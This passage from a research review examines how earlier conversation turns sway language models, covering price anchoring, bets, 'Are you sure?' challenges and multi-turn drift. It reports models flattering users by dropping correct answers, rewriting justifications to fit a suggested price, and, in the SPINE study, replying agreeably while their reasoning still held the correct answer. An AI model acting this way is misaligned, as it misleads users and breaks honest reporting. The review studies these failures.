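| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

In both games, at least 94% of each model's conversations included a change. A user would often not have noticed it. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers never contradicted each other, because at least one item on the list always fitted all of them. When someone asks such a model what it picked, it may find an item that fits the conversation so far instead of reporting an earlier decision.

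Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible answer without opposing advice, while in other models an unwritten choice could change after a single innocuous question. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the size of the difference means little, but a written answer can constrain later answers in a way that an unwritten one often does not. Luo and colleagues also state that a choice becomes stable once it is written in the text, but they give no figures.

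The architecture allows a model to avoid such drift. The vectors it computes for the opening instructions stay the same as the conversation grows, so the model could in principle recover the same choice from them at later positions. It could also follow a fixed rule, such as always picking the third item. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities close to those it gave at the first check, the share of turns on which its choice changed fell from 37% to 14%. Even then, the choice changed at least once in 95% of conversations.

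Reasoning did not solve the problem either. It reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes from 100% to 71% of turns with numbers, but raised them from 12% to 33% with things. A model can write its choice in its reasoning, but older Claude models drop that reasoning before the next turn, so the choice is lost. Newer models that keep their reasoning could read the choice again later, so it should act more like a visible answer. Luo and colleagues did not test any of these newer models. If a user asks an older model to privately estimate a bicycle's price and requests the figure several messages later, the model may give a number it has only just produced.

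## Experiments that challenge an answer with a later message

Users who doubt a model's answer often write "Are you sure?" and add their own suggestion. In the bicycle example, the user mentions the friend's $900 after reading the model's estimate of $400. Such a message can change the answer because it is the newest text in the conversation, because it shows that the user disagrees, and because it may contain new evidence.

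### Eight suggested prices for a T-shirt

In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 price recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played a senior pricing strategist and recommended a launch price for a premium cotton T-shirt. The product description gave a unit cost of $12 and competitors' price ranges of $10–35 for fast fashion, $40–95 for premium basics and $100–180 for luxury basics. The T-shirt belonged in the premium range. Across 1,000 runs each without a suggested price, Claude's recommendations averaged $63.71 and GPT-5.4 Mini's averaged $56.97.

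In the other runs, the user relayed one of eight suggested prices. One was the model's own median price, $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Four were about 20% and 55% above and below that median. The last three were the same for both models and hard to defend: $10 (below cost), $160 (well into the luxury range) and $1,000. The user attributed the price to an intern, a colleague, a manager, an outside consulting firm, the consulting firm McKinsey, "a previous analysis" or another language model.

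Cohen and Hage-Youssef also varied when the suggestion came. In the early version, it was a sentence in the opening message, between the product description and the instructions. In the late version, the model first recommended a price without any suggestion. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added the same sentence about the source, beginning with "In fact". The late version included only conversations in which the model's first price differed from the suggested one.

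The table gives the average change from the model's usual price across all seven sources:

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT-5.4 Mini) | Claude, early suggestion | Claude, after one challenge | GPT-5.4 Mini, early suggestion | GPT-5.4 Mini, after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.9 | −$0.1 | −$5.3 | $0.0 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.4 | −$29.4 | −$8.3 | −$0.2 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.4 | −$11.7 | −$4.5 | −$2.2 |
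| $78 / $70 | +$6.4 | +$14.0 | +$11.4 | +$3.8 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.4 | +$26.9 | +$17.8 | +$1.8 |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.2 | +$15.8 | +$12.7 | +$0.7 |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.5 | $0.0 | +$5.6 | +$0.2 |

Claude moved part of the way towards a plausible early suggestion but usually copied a late one. After one challenge, it adopted the suggested price in 99.6% of conversations when that price was $52, 97.5% when it was $78 and 63.6% when it was $100. It also rewrote its justification to match. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a shirt. When the user replied that an intern had suggested $160, Claude changed its price to $160 and wrote that the materials and European production put the shirt in the luxury range. The new justification cited a 92.5% gross margin and did not mention the intern.

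GPT-5.4 Mini accepted challenges less often, adopting $70 in 32.1% of conversations, $90 in 0.8%, and $160 in none. At every price in the table, an early suggestion moved its average price more than a challenge did, yet Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge moves both models' prices more. Their conclusion seems to come from counting exact matches, which at $70 rose from 7.0% with an early suggestion to 32.1% after a challenge. With the early suggestion, GPT-5.4 Mini usually settled just below $70, so 85.2% of its prices were within $2 of the suggestion, compared with 36.3% after a challenge.

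For suggestions about 20% above and below each model's median, Claude's anchoring index, calculated from average prices instead of medians, rises from 0.45 with an early suggestion to 0.99 after a challenge. GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.69 to 0.26. The later message influenced Claude more than the early suggestion did and GPT-5.4 Mini less, even though both models received the same prompts apart from the prices.

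### Repeated challenges and two clusters of prices

If the model did not adopt the suggested price, the user challenged it up to four more times, now asking whether it was "really sure" and repeating the suggestion. By the end, GPT-5.4 Mini had adopted $47 and $70 in slightly more than two thirds of conversations, but $90 in only 10.7% and $160 in almost none. Claude had adopted $30 and $100 in more than 99% of its conversations.

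Claude's prices after a challenge tended to form two clusters, one at exactly the suggested price and one near its original recommendation, so the average can be a price that Claude rarely gave. When "a previous analysis" suggested $160, Claude's average after one challenge was $89, but about a quarter of its answers were $160 and most of the rest were close to its usual price. The split was less clear when the suggestion was $100. After the first challenge, the answers other than $100 averaged about $74, so some of them must have moved partway toward it.

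The two clusters suggest that Claude was choosing between its own price and the user's instead of adjusting gradually. Tversky and Kahneman's account of anchoring as insufficient adjustment does not describe this behavior well.

Claude also resisted the lowest price, $10, much more than it resisted $160. In conversations where it had not adopted the price after the first challenge, it still held out at the end 87% of the time against $10 and 19% of the time against $160. Cohen and Hage-Youssef call the two prices equally indefensible, but at $10 the company would lose at least $2 on every shirt from its first production run, while at $160 it would make a large profit on any shirt it sold. The description also listed luxury competitors at $100–180, which Claude could use to justify $160. The rates for $30 and $100 were nearly equal, at 3% and 2%. Neither model ever adopted $1,000.

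### Recency, sycophancy or new information

Recency, sycophancy and a reasonable use of evidence could each make a model adopt a price that a user suggests late in a conversation. They differ in what drives the change:

- With recency, the position of the price matters. It should have the same effect whoever suggests it, and less effect if it comes earlier.
- With sycophancy, the user's opinion matters. The model should favor the price that the user seems to prefer, wherever it appears.
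- With a reasonable use of evidence, the reliability of the source and the plausibility of the price matter. The order should make no difference unless it carries information.

None of these explanations alone accounts for the pricing experiment. Claude didn't adopt $1,000, as it would have if it simply followed the last number. Both models also gave less weight to extreme prices, as a sensible adviser would. After a challenge, GPT-5.4 Mini adopted $70 in 67.0% of conversations when the price came from McKinsey and 15.2% when it came from an intern. It is reasonable to give McKinsey's price more weight than an intern's.

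Claude's treatment of the intern is harder to defend, because an intern's opinion about the price of a T-shirt is equally good evidence whether it comes early or after a challenge. The intern's suggestion of $52 lowered Claude's average price by $2.66 when it came early. When it came after a challenge, Claude adopted it in 99.0% of conversations, which lowered the average by almost $12.

But, as in the bicycle example, the late version also added the model's own first answer and a hint that it was wrong. The phrase "in fact" also suggests that the user believes the source. The early version followed the suggestion with instructions to consider costs, competitors and customers' willingness to pay, which the late version's follow-up did not repeat. To isolate timing, the experiment would have needed a neutral follow-up that passed on the suggested price without questioning the first answer.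 A follow-up that questioned the answer without suggesting a price would have shown how much the doubt contributed.

Some shifts in the early version weren't anchoring either. When an intern suggested $58, which was already GPT-5.4 Mini's median price, the model's average price rose from $56.97 to $63.04. The average moved past the suggestion, perhaps because the model took the intern's endorsement as a sign that the price was too low.

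Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice too much weight even when it came from another language model, so this overreaction doesn't require sycophancy towards the user.

### Bets between a user and a friend

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, separated recency from sycophancy more cleanly by independently varying the order of two opinions and which one belonged to the user. In a single prompt, the user said that they and a friend had bet on a factual question, such as which river is the longest, and gave both answers. The model then named the winner. Each of 100 questions appeared in four versions, with the user right or wrong and the user's answer first or last. Ben Natan and Tsur ran each version 50 times, for 20,000 answers per model.

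These are the percentages of answers in which the model sided with the user:

| Version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, speaks first | 81.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| User right, speaks last | 83.9 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 99.0 |
| User wrong, speaks first | 2.0 | 4.9 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| User wrong, speaks last | 4.8 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |

With all four models, the user did better when speaking last, whether the user was right or wrong. The average advantage of speaking last ranged from 2.5 percentage points for Claude to 10.7 for Gemini. The difference was statistically significant in every comparison except the one for GPT-4o when the user was right.

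An impartial model would side with the user half the time across the four versions, because the user is right in half of them. GPT-4o and Gemini slightly favored the user, siding with them in 53% and 56% of cases. Claude and Mistral Large favored the friend, siding with the user in only 43% and 45% of cases, but they were still more likely to side with whoever spoke last. The recency effect therefore doesn't depend on a bias toward the user.

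In bets between friends, where neither party was the user, Gemini and Mistral Large still significantly favored the second speaker, while Claude and GPT-4o did not. Ben Natan and Tsur conclude that recency and sycophancy amplify each other. The table alone can't show this, because two separate biases that add together would produce the same pattern. The bets between friends offer some support, but they had half as many runs, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

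The models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes them choose the most likely next token, so the 50 runs of each prompt were probably nearly identical. The 20,000 answers come from only 400 different prompts, so the significance tests may overstate how well the results would hold for other questions.

Claude and Mistral Large no longer favored the friend in an experiment without a bet. The user either gave a single answer and asked "Am I right?" or passed on a friend's answer and asked "Is my friend right?" Ben Natan and Tsur speculate that training for fairness makes some models overcompensate when agreeing with the user would make someone else lose the bet.

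No message challenges an earlier answer in a bet, so these numbers measure the effect of position without a challenge. They are much smaller than Claude Haiku 4.5's near-total adoption of late prices. The experiments used different models and tasks, but the gap makes it unlikely that position alone explains the pricing result.

Position can also matter when there is only one opinion. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that five Llama and Qwen models agreed more with a claim when it came after the question than when it came before it. In Llama-3.0-8B, the increase was only 2.6 percentage points.

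### "Are you sure?" with and without an answer

In 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven tasks by asking only "Are you sure?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models changed 46% of their answers on average. The question contains no rival answer to copy, so a model that changes its answer is responding to the doubt itself, or perhaps using the chance to reconsider.

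Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the doubt from the suggested answer. The model Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways:

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Correct answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 |
| A challenge with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
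| The right answer, without a challenge | 57 | 10 |
| A wrong answer, without a challenge | 1 | 77 |
| A challenge and the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| A challenge and a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The bare challenge made the model abandon 60% of its correct answers and fix only 15% of its errors. Suggesting an answer had a strong effect even when the user did not say the model was wrong. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 70% of its errors after reading the right answer and abandoned 65% of its correct answers after reading a wrong one, so having answered correctly did little to stop it from switching. Other models were better at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones. When the message included a challenge, Microsoft's Phi-4 corrected 50 answers after a right suggestion and abandoned only 8 correct answers after a wrong one.

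Whether an objection only doubts an answer or names another one affects research on timing. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark for sycophancy, reported more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after. But an objection that comes first has to name an alternative, because the model has not yet given an answer to doubt, whereas SycEval's mildest objections to an existing answer only express doubt. Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, an objection that names an answer after the model has given its own.

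Across five combinations of model and task, models followed the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the objection named an answer. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five combinations. Its direction depended on the model, as it did with the T-shirt prices. Llama-3.1-8B followed the user more often when the objection came after it had answered, by 33 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on open-ended ones. Qwen2.5-3B also followed late objections more often, by 14 points. Qwen3-4B followed early objections more often on multiple-choice questions, by 20 points, and showed no significant difference on open-ended ones.

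The position of a formatting instruction can also change such results. Gupta and colleagues put the instruction to answer with a single letter in the original question instead of in the objection. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then abandoned correct answers 19 percentage points more often, while Qwen3-4B did so 8 points less often. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, so position may not explain all of the difference.

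Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, kept the opposing argument the same and changed its role in the conversation. They paired a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with a different answer from another model. In one version, a user presented the second model's reasoning as a reply to the first answer. In the other, the first model read both answers in a single prompt and judged which was more accurate. The eight models, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, were more likely to accept the opposing answer when it came as a reply from the user.

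Since the argument was identical, its quality can't explain the difference. But the reply came from the user and was also the latest message, so the experiment doesn't separate sycophancy from recency. Some of Kim and Khashabi's other results suggest that social cues matter. Models switched to the user's answer more often after casual remarks such as "The answer should be C" than after formally worded critiques, even when the remarks gave no reason. They were also more likely to accept an objection that included detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong.

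### When a challenge improves the answer

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both the correct answers that models abandoned after a challenge and the errors they fixed. Counting only the abandoned answers would make every change look like a failure. Four small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a response before giving a final answer.

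The length of that response determined whether the challenge helped. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% of its correct answers and fixed 12.3% of its errors, and its accuracy did not change significantly. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% but fixed 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Most of the longer replies were complete, whereas the 96-token limit often cut the model off mid-reasoning.

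Whether a challenge helps also depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of errors fixed) − (share right at first × share of correct answers abandoned)

Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first, so the change in accuracy is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. With the same two rates, a challenge would lower accuracy if the model started out more than 76% accurate, because it would have more correct answers to lose and fewer errors to fix. The same tendency to reconsider can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

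The user's doubt may not have caused the gain. Lee read the first answer directly from the model's probabilities, before the model had written any reasoning, so the challenge was also its first chance to work through the question. A neutral request to check the answer might have helped as much. Still, the result shows that a change after "Are you sure?" can come from better reasoning, even though the message adds no information about the question.

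This may also partly explain the contrast with Tran's experiment, where a bare challenge was very harmful. Tran's model gave brief answers to trivia questions, which depend mainly on recall, so it had little to work through.

### Sustained pressure on current models

More recent models also give in when a user keeps objecting. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who holds a false belief and never accepts a correction. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors under the road. For up to 25 turns, the simulated user answered each of the tested model's messages with a new argument. The tested model "collapsed" if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

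| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct fact in its first reply. The rates can't fall as conversations get longer, because a single collapse ends the conversation and counts as a failure. They therefore measure how often a persistent user eventually succeeds, not whether each new message has more influence than the last. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, but a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 88% of its verdicts.

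Tang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning where it was accessible. In 50% to 89% of the collapses they examined, depending on the model and question type, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. If recency had replaced the model's earlier assessment with the user's claim, the reasoning should have changed too. These cases fit sycophancy better than recency, because the model still had the right answer available and gave the user a different one.

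Spreading pressure over several messages doesn't always increase its effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found more sycophancy when the user's opinion came over several rounds than in one, in all three models tested. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. It found less sycophancy in the models' reasoning under multi-turn pressure on every dataset except PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images.

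## Longer conversations, constructed and real

Many long conversations contain no challenge. The user adds details, asks for changes or moves on to another subject, and the model's earlier replies stay in its context window. To find out how this text affects later answers, some researchers write or simulate the whole conversation, which lets them control every message. Others delete parts of recorded chats between people and models.

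### A history of earlier verdicts

Companies sometimes have a model judge many items in one conversation, because a new conversation for each item costs more. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether the earlier verdicts change the later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item appeared on its own and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 scripted exchanges, in which the verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The experiment took 84,088 calls to the models, with ten runs per condition.

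The majority verdict with a history differed from the one without in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The share was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model whose verdicts on an item vary can give a different majority in another ten runs. Chance probably explains only a small part, because the runs without a history agreed with each other about 97% of the time.

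Temkit concludes that models conform to the earlier verdicts, with an overall drift towards "no", but the study's own formula implies the opposite. The score is the probability of a target answer with the history, minus its probability without it. The target is "no" after mostly-"no" and balanced histories, and "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means that the models were less likely to say "no" with the history than without it.

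| History | Target answer | Average score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "No" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | "No" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "Yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

The raw answers support this reading. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano judged a comment about "the dumbest idea I've ever heard" inappropriate in all ten runs. After ten exchanges with mostly "no" answers, it judged the same comment appropriate in all ten. In a separate test on code, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B both gave "yes" a higher probability after either kind of skewed history.

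All three kinds of history made the models more lenient on average, and mostly-"no" histories had the largest effect, perhaps because an ordinary item looks better after a series of bad ones. Anchoring on the earlier verdicts would have made another "no" more likely after a run of "no" answers. The difference between histories is less certain than the overall shift toward leniency, since Temkit warns that the averages for different histories don't cover exactly the same mix of items.

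The content of the history mattered more than its presence. When Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts on code with 50 trivia questions and answers, the drop in "no" answers shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. The scripted verdicts were all correct, so they may have corrected an overly strict standard by serving as worked examples. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.13 on the code items, although Temkit had designed a third of them to be clearly good. Some of the changed verdicts may have been improvements.

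Temkit also had three models judge all 21 items on a subject in one conversation, so the history consisted of each model's own verdicts. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. However, a model that judged every item correctly, uninfluenced by its earlier answers, would show almost the same rise.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

A user who wants to know the price of a bicycle might mention the model first, the recent service two messages later and the dented frame after that. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations like this. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including writing code and solving math problems. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. In one case, the user first asked how long it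 would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, then explained in later messages how fast he made snowballs, how many he wanted and how fast they melted.

Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the models received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it complete in one. The models kept 95% of their score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting the instruction lost little information.

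Much of the loss seems to come from models answering too early. On the code and math tasks, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when a model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and Laban and colleagues argue that models then rely on those guesses even after the user supplies the facts. The simulation stopped as soon as any attempt was correct, so models that answered early did worse despite having more chances to succeed.

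This comparison is only a correlation, since the models chose when to answer and may have tended to answer some kinds of problems earlier than others. But the later answers also showed signs of the earlier ones. Successive attempts grew longer on most of the tasks Laban and colleagues measured. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete instruction, which suggests the models were adding to old attempts instead of starting again.

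Another version of the experiment bears directly on whether a model simply follows the latest message. At the end of the conversation, the user restated all the pieces in one message. A model that used only this message should have done as well as a model that received the same pieces in a new conversation. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| Model | Pieces one at a time | The same, with a full restatement at the end | All pieces in one message, new conversation |
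|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

Restating all the necessary facts in the final message recovered about half of the loss. The newest message clearly influenced the answer, but the earlier conversation still made it worse.

More recent models have the same problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between complete and gradual instructions. Gradual instructions lowered GPT-4o's average score by 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna (0.137) and Grok 4.5 (0.164), but larger for DeepSeek V3.2 (0.211) and Qwen3-14B (0.224).

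### Opening offers, biased remarks and debates

In a price negotiation, the opening offer stays in the conversation while both sides respond to it. Takenami and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated negotiations between models and instructed the seller to use anchoring. The anchors influenced the models, although reasoning models were less susceptible. Some influence is reasonable, because an opening offer is a clue to what the seller will accept.

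A user's remark can also contain biased reasoning without proposing any number. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether such remarks make a model's own decisions more biased. They studied nine biases, including anchoring, framing and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a project will take). Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of these biases. A score between −1 and 1 compares the model's decisions in the two versions, and the researchers averaged its absolute value.

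Each of the eight models, most of them from 2024, faced the scenarios in a single prompt, after a neutral remark from the user and after a biased one. The neutral remark is an important control because it separates the effect of having an earlier message from the effect of what that message contains. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | No earlier remark | Neutral remark | Biased remark |
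|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A biased remark raised Llama-3.1-8B's bias score from 0.350 to 0.401, but a neutral remark raised it even more. Without the neutral remark for comparison, the increase would have looked like an effect of the user's bias. The neutral remark increased measured bias in seven of the eight models, and in five of those, bias was significantly lower with the biased remark than with the neutral one. A remark containing a particular bias also did not increase that bias more than it increased the others. The anchoring scores hardly changed in either comparison.

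However, besides adding a few sentences, the neutral remark split the scenario across several messages and let the model reply before making its decision. Also, because the score uses absolute values, a shift in the unexpected direction counts as bias, so a model whose decisions merely became more erratic would get a higher bias score.

Models' answers change much more when the other side is trying to persuade them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. The models then debated each question for ten rounds with a model from another family and answered it again. GPT-5 shifted 54.7% of its "stated beliefs", DeepSeek V3.1 shifted 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted 24.9%.

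A stated belief in this experiment is a choice between two opposing statements, so the 54.7% is the share of GPT-5's choices that changed after the debate. A model that went from barely favoring a statement to barely opposing it would count the same as one that completely reversed its position. Geng and colleagues also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side.

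The choice of questions also favored large shifts. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues picked requests that one model in the pair accepted and the other refused, so the debaters started from opposite positions. Some of the models' answers would probably have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question twice. A model that changes its answer in response to a good argument is also not necessarily unreliable.

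In another part of the study, the same four models and two others read long political texts, with nobody arguing against them. GPT-5 then changed its choices on political survey questions in 13.5% of cases, and Grok 4 in 27.2%. The two parts of the study used different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but for GPT-5 the debate seems to have mattered far more than just reading more text.

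### Real chats without the model's replies

Unlike simulated users, who keep to a script, real users change the subject and make requests unrelated to earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied 350 recorded chats of 5 to 10 exchanges each, on subjects such as coding, business and creative writing. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each user message after the first, with different parts of the conversation removed. The study extends the two-turn tests, which hid a single answer, by hiding all of a model's earlier replies at once.

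GPT-5 then compared each response with the one the same model had given when it had the full conversation. It judged which was better and which stayed more on topic, with ties allowed. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with about 93% of them.

| What the model could read besides the latest message | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably well |
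|---|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with each reply replaced by a placeholder | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a fairly loose standard here, because it includes cases where the full conversation won significantly more often, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than 10 percentage points. Even by this standard, removing all the replies lowered quality in three of the four models, though Huang, Choshen and colleagues call the loss modest. The models did not need most of the wording of earlier replies, but they often needed some record of their content.

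Huang, Choshen and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of the later user messages could be answered without any of the earlier conversation. Others depended only on what the user had written before, such as a question about a passage pasted into the first message. The model's earlier replies were essential when a user referred to them directly. For example, one user had asked for references and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. A model can't identify that reference without seeing the list.

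In the main experiment, the replies came from the original chats, so the tested models were usually reading another model's words in the assistant's turns. A second version used each model's own replies instead, and removing them often made no difference to quality. This doesn't show that models gain nothing from their own words, because the user messages still came from the original chats. For example, a user's complaint about the second reference would refer to a list that the model had never written. Such mismatches would make the model's own replies less useful than in a real conversation.

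Earlier replies can also cause errors. In one chat, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a UMAP setting into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug, but it wrote the code correctly when it couldn't see its earlier reply. Huang, Choshen and colleagues call such cases "context pollution". They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for context pollution in 729 responses from GPT-5.2, and it flagged 14.3%. Most often, GPT-5.2 had continued with the content or style of an earlier reply when the user wanted something else.

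To check whether a long history causes these errors regardless of its content, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated 96 of the flagged responses. None of the new responses had the problem, but this was almost guaranteed because unrelated text contains no UMAP setting to copy. The test also lacked a control in which GPT-5.2 answered again with the original replies, so some of the errors might have disappeared anyway.

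### Replies that help and replies that hurt

Li and colleagues measured the effect of earlier replies on tasks whose answers software can check. They used simulated conversations like those of Laban and colleagues, in which the facts arrive gradually. After each conversation ended, they replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model write its final answer again. The scoring method depended on the task. For code, they ran the program on test cases.

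Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. This small average conceals large effects in both directions:

- On tasks where the model had to turn a request into commands for other software, removing the replies raised the score by 0.223.
- On coding tasks, it lowered the score by 0.133, and four of the five models did worse.
- DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 on average across all tasks, while the other four models gained.

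Li and colleagues don't explain why code is different. Perhaps an earlier draft helps because a model can extend a working program as new requirements arrive, whereas it has to replace a command that contains a wrong guess. Among tasks graded only as right or wrong, removing the replies fixed 51% of the failures and spoiled 15% of the successes.

Some of those changes would have happened without any editing, since models don't always give the same final answer twice. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B. Removing the replies raised the score by 0.358 more than regenerating the final answer did, so ordinary variation does not explain the gains in that group.

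They then replaced one reply at a time and let the model continue from there. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse when it got the facts gradually than when it got a complete instruction. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the final score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% lowered it. Selecting poor results exaggerates the benefit, because a failed right-or-wrong task can't get any worse. Compared with unedited reruns on Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply raised the score by only 0.085 on average.

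### Length, position and authorship

Laban and colleagues split the same instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models did worse when the instructions came in two pieces instead of one, and further splitting made little difference. Li and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing each reply with "Acknowledged", repeated to match the reply's word count. On 264 conversations, this raised the score by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared only once. The gain therefore came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the conversation.

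Longer exposure increased some effects. Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another. Most changes in stated choices came in the early rounds, but the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation continued. In Temkit's experiment, 5 and 50 scripted verdicts had similar effects overall. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the probability of "yes" was higher after 50 verdicts than after 5, by 4 points when the verdicts were mostly "no" and by 13 points when they were mostly "yes".

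Temkit's test of position could not have detected whether the position of skewed exchanges matters, because those exchanges had no measurable effect of their own. Temkit put five mostly-"no" exchanges at the start of a 50-exchange history, at the end or spread throughout, and balanced the other 45. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B then judged code. Their average scores for the three placements were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, which are statistically indistinguishable. The average was about the same, −0.38, after a fully balanced history of 50 exchanges, where the two models scored −0.30 and −0.45.

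In one task studied by Laban and colleagues, the user supplied new documents with each message, and the model updated a summary with citations. The model cited documents from the first and latest messages more often than those from the middle. By the eighth message, 20% of the citations were to documents from that message, compared with 8% each for the second and third messages. The model's earlier summaries had already cited the older documents, so their influence may have come partly through its own replies. Other researchers found the same U-shaped pattern within single prompts, whereas here the text came in separate messages.

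Li and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the model's replies. The effect of replacing a reply was almost uncorrelated with the number of user messages after it (−0.005), so replies close to the final request were not consistently more influential than older ones. A correlation near zero rules out a steady trend but does not rule out a U-shape.

Authorship is the hardest of the three to isolate. Deleting a model's reply removes both the information in it and the sign that the model wrote it, and none of these studies kept the information while changing the author. Models seem to accept whatever is in the assistant's turns as their own. When Huang, Choshen and colleagues put unrelated text there, GPT-5.2 in one case apologized for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text". In the two-turn experiments that relabeled a single answer, models sometimes defended an answer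 more strongly when it appeared to be their own. To test whether this persists over a long conversation, an experimenter could put the same mistaken estimate in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then supply the real facts over the next ten messages.

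## Measurements inside the model

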